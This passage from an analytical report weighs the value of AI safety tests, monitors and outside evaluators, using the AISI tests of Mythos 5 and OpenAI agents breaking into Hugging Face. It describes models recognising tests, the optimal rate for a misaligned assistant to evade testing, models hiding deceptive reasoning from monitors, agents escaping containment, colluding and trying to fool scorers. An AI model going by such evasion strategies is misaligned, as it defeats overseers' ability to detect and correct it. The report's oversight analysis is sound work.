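| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to carry out the attack, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do with more skill or an easier target. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, these scenarios revealed a large difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic's pre-release assessment had rated about equal.

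### Better behaviour or better recognition

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned a possible test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to its developers' intentions and limits. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

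Published readings of the models' internal activity put a rough limit on how much of the drop in attacks recognition could explain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of Anthropic's own audit transcripts in which these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, which was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the 35% also held in AISI's scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have behaved like Mythos 5, recognition could have prevented an attack in at most 35% of runs, leaving an attack rate of at least 25%. The measured rate was 0.3%, so roughly 25 points of the drop would have to come from something else, such as better training.

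That is encouraging, but the 35% comes from different scenarios and from an AI judge's scores. The share could be much higher in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic measures how often this awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour.

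An experiment could supply that estimate. The evaluator would write several versions of each scenario, with more or fewer signs of being a test, and randomly assign them to runs of the same model. If misconduct is equally rare in the versions that the model takes for real, its behaviour has probably improved. The model was misbehaving less because it recognised the tests if misconduct rises as the signs disappear. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not gives weaker evidence, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the most artificial.

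By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% misbehaviour rate could be too high. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model that reasons as if nothing is real may do things in a simulation that it would not do in use. In the panel's terms, this can raise the false-alarm rate, whereas suspicion of a safety test lowers the detection rate.

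Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence. They have good reason to, because Mythos 5 labelled a real person as simulated and attacked anyway.

### What a wrong detection rate costs

The panel has a false-alarm rate of 20%, so if a flawed model looks exactly like a sound one whenever it recognises a review, the panel will flag it in only 20% of those reviews. If the model recognises 80% of reviews, the detection rate falls from 70% to 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. If it recognises all of them, the detection rate falls to 20%, the same as the false-alarm rate, and a flag carries no information.

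The developer still believes the detection rate is 70%, so it holds flagged models and releases the rest. With a true detection rate of d and a 10% prior, this policy is worth 60d − 18, in millions of dollars per model. The 60d is the harm avoided by holding flawed models, and the 18 is the profit lost by holding sound ones.

| True detection rate | Panel's value at a 10% prior | Panel's value at a 20% prior |
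|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 28 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 |
| 20% | −6 | −32 |

At 30%, the panel is worth nothing, and at 20% it costs the developer 6 before the reviewers' fee.

The last column is worse because, with a 20% prior, the developer would have held every model without the panel, so it releases the flawed models that the panel misses only because the panel cleared them. With a 10% prior, it would have released every model anyway, so the panel's misses cause no additional harm. A developer should therefore worry most about test recognition when a clean result is its main reason for releasing a model.

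More reviews of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the panel would keep clearing models that recognise when it is reviewing them, and its record would look consistent.

### The detection rate as a result of the game

So far d has been a fixed number that the developer got wrong. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows why it may not be fixed. In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never writes insecure code in testing. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code when it is in use.

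If a misaligned assistant always misbehaved in 1% of tasks, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. Passing them all would cut the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant's rate of misbehaviour, p, adapts to the tests, although it cannot tell a test from a real task. It gains 1 each time it misbehaves in use and nothing otherwise, so over N tests its expected gain is

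(1 − p)ᴺ × 10,000p

This is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 tests. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, so passing them all lowers the probability of misalignment only to 27%.

Running 10,000 tests instead doesn't make the company more likely to catch the assistant, because the best p falls to about 0.01% and the chance of passing stays at 37%. Someone who had measured the earlier 0.1% and assumed it would stay the same would expect 10,000 tests to catch the assistant almost every time. The extra tests do restrain the assistant, since a misaligned one that passes now writes insecure code about once in 10,000 uses instead of ten times.

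The 63% detection rate therefore depends on the whole arrangement, including the number of tests and the company's release rule. It is the rate at equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's. If the company changes its rule, the assistant's best reply changes, and so does the detection rate. The EVSI formula takes the detection rate as given, but here an analyst has to work it out from both sides' incentives.

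All of this depends on the assistant being unable to recognise the tests. A misaligned assistant that always recognises them passes every time, so the results provide no evidence about its intentions. Kovařík and colleagues also find that extra tests can be useless even when recognition is only partial, if ordinary use often includes things that no test could include.

A model doesn't need humanlike intentions for any of this. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. In another of the paper's examples, researchers tried to remove digital organisms that replicated quickly by measuring their speed in test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly outside those tests.

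Kovařík and colleagues present their models as simple illustrations. Mythos 5 hardly fits these models, because it misbehaved in most of AISI's scenarios and rarely suspected that they were testing its alignment. The models are more relevant to Mythos 5's successors, which score well on alignment tests and often suspect that they are being tested.

### When training spoils the signal

Monitoring has the same weakness if it relies on something the model can change. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. But Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and kept the behaviour.

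Suppose a model takes 100 improper shortcuts and mentions 90 in its written reasoning. After its developer penalises it for the shortcuts it mentions, it still takes 100 but mentions only 60. A monitor that depends on the written reasoning can now catch at most 60% of the shortcuts, down from 90%. Anyone who counted only the mentions would wrongly conclude that the training had cut shortcuts by a third.

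Monitoring in the release decision also had a 90% detection rate. If that fell to 60% in the same way, and the company still withdrew the flawed models it caught after three months, the value of monitoring would drop from 38.7 to 25.2. The expert panel, which added nothing to monitoring at the original rate, would add about 5.5. Training that makes a monitoring signal less reliable can therefore make reviewers worth paying for again, provided the model doesn't recognise their tests.

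Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar result at OpenAI, where a model penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. The thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o became less useful in much the same way, because OpenAI first rewarded the model for them and then used them to judge it. A signal is most useful as a check if nobody trains on it. Retraining a model repeatedly until it passes a test also turns the test into a target, even if nobody uses the score as a reward.

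### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary work. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, tests that the assistant cannot recognise catch 63% of misaligned assistants and restrain the rest. Developers can also measure how convincing a test is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal traffic. A perfect simulation would produce these signs about as often, so the 89% for GPT-6 Astra means that AISI's scenarios were far from convincing that model.

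AISI's July test was realistic because it used the real internet, but this also put outsiders at risk. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls on what its models can reach. Realistic tests are also unlikely to stay ahead of models permanently, because a more capable AI can help write better tests but may also be better at recognising them.

### Watching ordinary use

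A developer can instead monitor the model in real work. Before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, a team spent 24 hours checking its alignment. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, that review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. This favours monitoring, although 24 hours is a short review.

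Monitors can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's first alert, by contrast, came from unusual network traffic. An operator who monitors a model's actions as well as its explanations has a signal that doesn't depend on those explanations being honest or correct.

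After four such incidents, Anthropic searched its records for others. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding all four does not establish that the search catches every such incident, because a search that caught only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which may accept another Claude model's excuses too readily.

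### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble in a model's internal calculations. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which internal readings showed reasoning about how to avoid detection by an automated grader, but this did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Internal readings can therefore reveal signs of trouble that a monitor of written reasoning would miss.

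Someone still has to interpret readings of a model's internal activity. In the Anthropic audits that cheema describes, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that produce these readings, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A mistake by either could make the audit miss a problem or report one that doesn't exist. Training could also make the readings unreliable. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a developer who penalises a model whenever its internal readings look deceptive may end up with a model whose deception no longer shows up in them.

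If the panel costs 5 and the prior is 10%, the panel is worth its fee only if its detection rate is above about 38%. With a 20% prior, the threshold is about 51%. As with the planted refunds, a developer can measure the panel's real detection rate on models with deliberate flaws, as long as some of those models show the flaw less when they recognise a test. Until then, the developer should not treat 70% as the panel's detection rate for models that can recognise the review.

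## The Hugging Face breach: when the test itself does harm

AISI found no harm to outsiders from its July test of Mythos 5. In the same month, OpenAI's models left their test environment during a similar evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Howard's formulas leave out any harm the observation itself causes (assumption 4).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The company uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

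Afterwards, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on site examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

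According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

### The signs from May onwards

The message board began on May 12, during a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe several chances to notice what was happening.

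| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
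| July 4–5 | Agents crashed an internal service, and responders found that they had compromised it | Revoked the agents' credentials and restarted cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
| July 19–20 | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and connected them to the breach |

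Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, as Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's alert came six days later, too late to prevent any of the harm there. OpenAI realised its models might be responsible when it warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

The June 27 alert is the most important one for a safety budget. The tool worked, and responders found the right test two weeks before the breach. But the alert had no value because the test continued. The alert was probably easy to dismiss, because a test of hacking ability is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking.

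Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had also emailed executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no security protocols.

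### Adding harm to the price of a test

An analyst can repair the formula by subtracting the harm she expects the test to do. Let c be the price of the test, h(s) the probability that testing a model in state s causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, and D the average damage to everyone when it does. Then

net value = EVSI − c − Σₛ P(s) h(s) D

Suppose a test costs $5 million and has the same error rates as the expert panel, so its EVSI is $24 million when the chance of a flaw is 10%. A fifth of flawed models break out during the test, and sound ones never do. Each break-out costs the company $200 million and outsiders $1,000 million. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,200 million = $24 million, which lowers the test's net value from $19 million to −$5 million.

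| Harm the company counts | Expected harm | Net value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19 |
| Its own losses | 4 | 15 |
| Everyone's losses | 24 | −5 |

A company that counts only its own losses would still run the test. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision, so assumption 5, that the decision-maker bears the consequences, also failed.

The harm comes from the flawed models the test is meant to find, so a higher prior probability that the model is flawed can increase both the test's value and its danger. The test is worth buying at priors of 5.7–28.8%, but counting everyone's losses narrows that range to 12.5–15%, where the company is nearly indifferent between releasing the model and holding it.

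The formula counts only harm that wouldn't have happened without the test. If a company is going to release a model anyway, and the model would attack someone after release, a test may only make the attack happen sooner. This is a weak defence for OpenAI, because it never intended to release the model that drove the breach.

D is also hard to estimate. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. As with biological weapons, the average value of D may depend mostly on rare cases that nobody has observed.

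### Dangerous tasks that taught little

OpenAI might have avoided much of the danger without losing much information. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task gives the same result for every model, so it adds nothing to EVSI. But some of the 198 may only be very hard, and a first solution to one of those would be strong evidence of a new ability. OpenAI could have run the 198 separately with closer supervision instead of dropping them all.

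The agents' behaviour also made the test less informative. Because they pooled their work, their results no longer showed what each could do alone. Within hours of starting the message board, they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They believed the scorer would check their methods, so they didn't rely on it, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included that check. If the agents had submitted those answers, OpenAI could have mistaken cheating for hacking ability. The EVSI of 24 would then be too high, even before subtracting the harm.

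### Why the test needed monitoring

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most its models could do. With them on, a low score might show only that the classifiers had worked. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that limit risky behaviour in OpenAI's products.

In OpenAI's later experiments, its production instructions and software made the models as much as 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These results suggest that the released product was much safer than the models in the test, but they provide little evidence of how capable the underlying models were.

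A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't involve the same trade-off, since it leaves the model's answers unchanged. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That finding is plausible, because the agents were often blunt about what they were doing. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well they would do against an unfamiliar kind. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts assessed, though only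 on a small scale. A monitor that reads only the transcripts could miss such actions.

In the invented example, suppose a monitor costs 2 and stops 90% of break-outs before they do damage. The expected harm falls from 24 to 2.4, and the test and monitor together are worth 24 − 5 − 2 − 2.4 = 14.6. The test alone is worth −5, and the monitor alone is worth −2 because there is no test to monitor. The two are complements, so a company with only 5 to spend shouldn't run the test, because it can't afford the monitor as well.

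These figures assume that staff act on every alert. If they act in time on only half, the monitor stops 45% of break-outs, and the pair is worth 3.8. If staff ignore the alerts, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, the company would be better off buying neither.

### Harm before any release decision

Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had already decided not to release the model that ran about 95% of the agents. Perfect information would not have changed that decision, so the decision's EVPI was zero. A company that paid for checks only to inform its release decisions would have spent nothing on checking this model.

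The same problem affects models that a company does plan to release. Harm during training or testing has already happened by the time the company decides whether to release the model. That harm is the same either way, so preventing it adds nothing to a check's calculated value. The analysis has to start earlier, with the choice of whether to train or test the model and under what controls.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar argument 18 months before the breach. Manufacturers test cars for crash safety and toys for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company.

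The evaluation company Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The timeline supports this, since agents started the message board during training in May and the model behind most of the attack was never going to have a final test before release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to warnings.

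The argument doesn't show that earlier testing would have prevented the breach. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, but OpenAI's employees already had it. Some saw the message board in late May and others traced it to ExploitGym in June, but the tests continued. An outside evaluator might have understood the danger sooner, but she would also have needed the authority to stop a run, or someone with that authority who would listen.

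Final tests may still be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach, copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A final test with very hard tasks and other agents to talk to might reveal such a tendency before customers use a model, though too late to protect anyone during development. External deployment also still matters as a barrier to harm. GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of people only because OpenAI had released the model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, therefore goes too far when he says, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

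### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

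Pausing by default makes sense. In the example, a needless pause costs $100,000 and a break-out costs $1.2 billion, so a pause that would prevent the damage is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-out is above one in 12,000. The rule might not have stopped the June run, though, because it applies to alerts from the monitors of written reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. Staff also might not have classed the alert as severe.

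In its August account, OpenAI doesn't give a price for the extra monitoring, a false-alarm rate or the share of its work that the monitors now cover. It says only that the wider response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The expense and delays belong in the harm term as well, since OpenAI would have avoided many of them if the test had stayed contained.

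The outside investigation didn't assess these changes. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The researchers also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models' misaligned strategies had driven it. It also says OpenAI had found no more severe case of this kind involving its models.

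In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) set out six claims for evaluators inside a company to check, and Apollo announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal use of a model, which was not true of OpenAI's monitors in July. The second is that the monitors would detect an agent acting without authorisation. Evaluators need to check the two separately, because a high detection rate in monitored runs is not evidence about unmonitored runs.

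## Outside evaluators: findings that change no decision

Apollo's evaluators can tell OpenAI that a monitor has a gap, but only OpenAI can fix it. An outside review therefore violates assumption 5, that the decision-maker also sees the result, acts on it and bears the consequences. If OpenAI's executives would ignore any report, the review has no value for their decision, however skilled the evaluators are.

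### What companies did about the findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

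The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. They counted a company as having responded only if it published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in a policy document or measure, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

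The 86% figure depends on whether companies gave public credit as well as on what they did. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. By the Belfer Center's definition, that fix would count only if Anthropic had published it and credited METR. Companies may have made many such fixes quietly, but even if they dealt with half of the 154 findings this way, 77 significant risks, or 43% of the total, would remain without a response.

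The count could also make companies look too responsive. A company may have planned some of the 25 documented mitigations before it heard from the evaluators, in which case the finding changed nothing. The sample also excludes reviews that never led to a published report. A finding that the developer ignores can still be useful, because a hospital may decide not to buy the model or a rival may check its own model for the same flaw. The study tracked companies and policy, so it would miss most of these decisions.

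The expert panel in the release decision was worth $24 million because the company held back every model the panel flagged. If the company held back only 14% of them, the share of significant findings with a documented response, the panel would be worth about $3.4 million, which is less than its $5 million fee. At that fee, the panel is worth hiring only if the company acts on at least 21% of its flags.

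### Why a company may prefer not to know

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) why information can be worth different amounts to its owner and to society. He was mostly concerned with information that is worth more to its owner. A trader who learns tomorrow's prices today can make a large profit, but the money comes from other traders and nothing more gets produced. Safety reviews are usually worth less to whoever pays for them than to society, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

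Suppose a flawed model still does $600 million of harm, but the company bears only a share s of it. The company still collects the whole $100 million from a sound model. Of 1,000 models, the panel flags 70 flawed and 180 sound ones, so holding the flagged models saves the company 42,000s and costs it 18,000 (in millions of dollars). Per model, the panel is worth

42s − 18

to the company, or nothing if this is negative, since the company can ignore the flags. It is negative whenever the company bears less than 43% of the harm.

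| Share of harm the company bears | Panel's value to the company if it may ignore flags | Value to everyone if it may ignore flags | Value to the company if flags are binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −13.8 |

If flags are binding, the panel is worth 24 to everyone combined in all four rows. A company that bears half the harm would use a panel properly if it had one, but would not pay 5 for it because it is worth only 3 to the company. A company that bears a quarter of the harm would pay up to 7.5 to avoid a binding review.

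That company would still pay up to $15 million for perfect information, because even a quarter of $600 million is more than it earns from a flawed model. But it needs stronger evidence to give up a release. A flag would have to be six times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, and the panel's flags are only 3.5 times as likely. An outside evaluator who can show a reproducible failure is therefore more likely to change such a company's decision than one who reports a general concern.

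The company may also avoid a review that it is free to ignore. Charnock and colleagues note that courts can compel disclosure of audit findings, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Suppose a company would normally pay for 25% of the harm, but a court would make it pay for 60% if it had released a model after a flag. It would then hold flagged models that it would otherwise have released, and lose the same $7.5 million per model. Good's theorem does not apply, because the review changes the outcomes as well as the company's beliefs. The law can reduce the incentive to avoid review by making a company pay just as much if it failed to conduct one.

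### Evaluators inside the company

After the Hugging Face breach, the heads of several AI companies backed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. In a pilot of this arrangement at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that it never reached the monitors. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's view that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

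Finding the flaw did not ensure that Anthropic would fix it. METR's public report on the pilot describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had declined.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose such a procedure. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing each finding and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, as a last resort, to a government body. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and the company would have to say which recommendations it rejected and why. Casper co-wrote both this proposal and the Belfer Center study, and the proposal would produce the kind of public record that he and his colleagues could not find for that study.

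The GovAI plan would still leave the decision with the company. An American slaughterhouse may not operate without a federal inspector present, so work stops if the inspector is absent. No evaluator in the GovAI plan has the power to stop work this way. Publishing the findings puts pressure on a company only if customers, investors or officials care about them, and some agreements could prevent publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer block it. They recommend against letting a company suppress bad news, but note that an exit clause might persuade more companies to take part.

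A company that can choose when to invite reviewers may invite them when it expects a good result. A clean report from a review timed by the company is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from a scheduled review. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who stay permanently, with an outside colleague checking their work in case they become too friendly with the company.

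In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for evaluators who

- are independent of the company and keep editorial control
- come from several organisations with different expertise
- can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with only limited redactions
- have protection against retaliation, including loss of funding
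- have the same access as senior employees who do similar work

None of the five conditions requires a company to act on a finding. Several signatories run organisations that could supply the evaluators, so they have an interest in the outcome, though that is no reason to dismiss the letter.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This could help, provided the developer says in advance which decisions depend on each claim. For instance, if a company may use a model internally only because its monitors cover every run, a single unmonitored run should stop that use. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is a modest start. Its team of six has "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain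 the limits on its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair criticism of any plan that measures success by how much access evaluators get. In this report's terms, access can raise an evaluator's detection rate, but it does not make the executive any more likely to hold a flagged model.

### A compulsory wait

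In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would change the default. Besides requiring risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, it would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this wait internally.

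A waiting period means that an evaluator no longer has to persuade a busy executive to stop something already under way. But if a sound model's work is worth $100 million over a year, a 60-day wait costs $16.4 million and a 90-day wait costs $24.7 million. Suppose that evaluators find 70% of dangerous flaws during the 90 days and never stop a sound model, and that a missed flaw does the same total harm whenever the model starts work. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the wait prevents an average of $42 million in harm and costs an average of $22.2 million, so it is worthwhile.

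This holds only if somebody acts on what the evaluators find. If the company dealt with 14% of their findings, the same wait would prevent less than $6 million in harm and still cost $22.2 million. Without a duty to respond, the wait mostly just causes delay, so the power to block training matters more than the number of days. A shorter wait might be better if evaluators already know the company's systems and can start testing at once.

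Amodei's plan relies on Congress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, likewise called voluntary commitments a start but said they need to be backed by enforceable standards. Charnock and colleagues cite two existing legal duties to report. A California law has large developers regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an Illinois law requires a yearly outside audit. Both duties give information to someone outside the company, but neither requires that person to stop anything.

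The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, goes further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

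| Proposal | Who sees the findings | Who has to act | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | A safety executive, the board if serious, and the public | The executive must respond, but the company may refuse a recommendation | None built in |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The board and the public | Nobody | None built in |
| Amodei | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The developer must wait, and the government may block training | 60–90 days for a much stronger model |
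| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The regulator may block a model, and the developer pays for harm to others | Most measures start after 18 months |

### Capture, lost benefits and the burden of proof

One objection to Amodei's plans is that he runs a company his proposed rules would govern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

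The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A rich company can more easily afford a fixed cost such as an annual audit, so that cost can protect the leaders from smaller rivals. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would often affect the leader first. The more general worry is who writes the detailed tests, and a company should not have the final say on those.

Capture can happen without legislation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers already control the terms of outside evaluation, and that embedding could make this arrangement seem normal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 of developers' reports on their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves and helped fund some of the outside evaluators. Leicht argues in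 *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are also biased toward looking for alarming discoveries about new models, because these attract media attention. He suggests that evaluators should sell technical services and let others, such as government institutes, decide which services to order.

Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a model sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The calculations above count only the $100 million the company gains from each sound model. If users gained another $133 million or more from each one, holding every flagged model would do more harm than good, because 180 of the 250 flagged models are sound. As with the GPT-4o update, a short delay for more tests would cost much less than holding the models.

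In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour objects that evaluations let companies proceed until someone else proves that a system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Torchbearer Community, the campaign group he co-founded, adds in *Evaluating AI Capabilities* that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it.

Reversing the burden would make the rules stricter and also give the company a reason to pay for the review. The company that bears a quarter of the harm, for example, would otherwise pay to avoid the review. If it could release only models the panel clears, it would earn nothing without the panel. With the panel, it would release 720 sound models and 30 flawed ones out of 1,000, for an average gain of $67.5 million across all 1,000.

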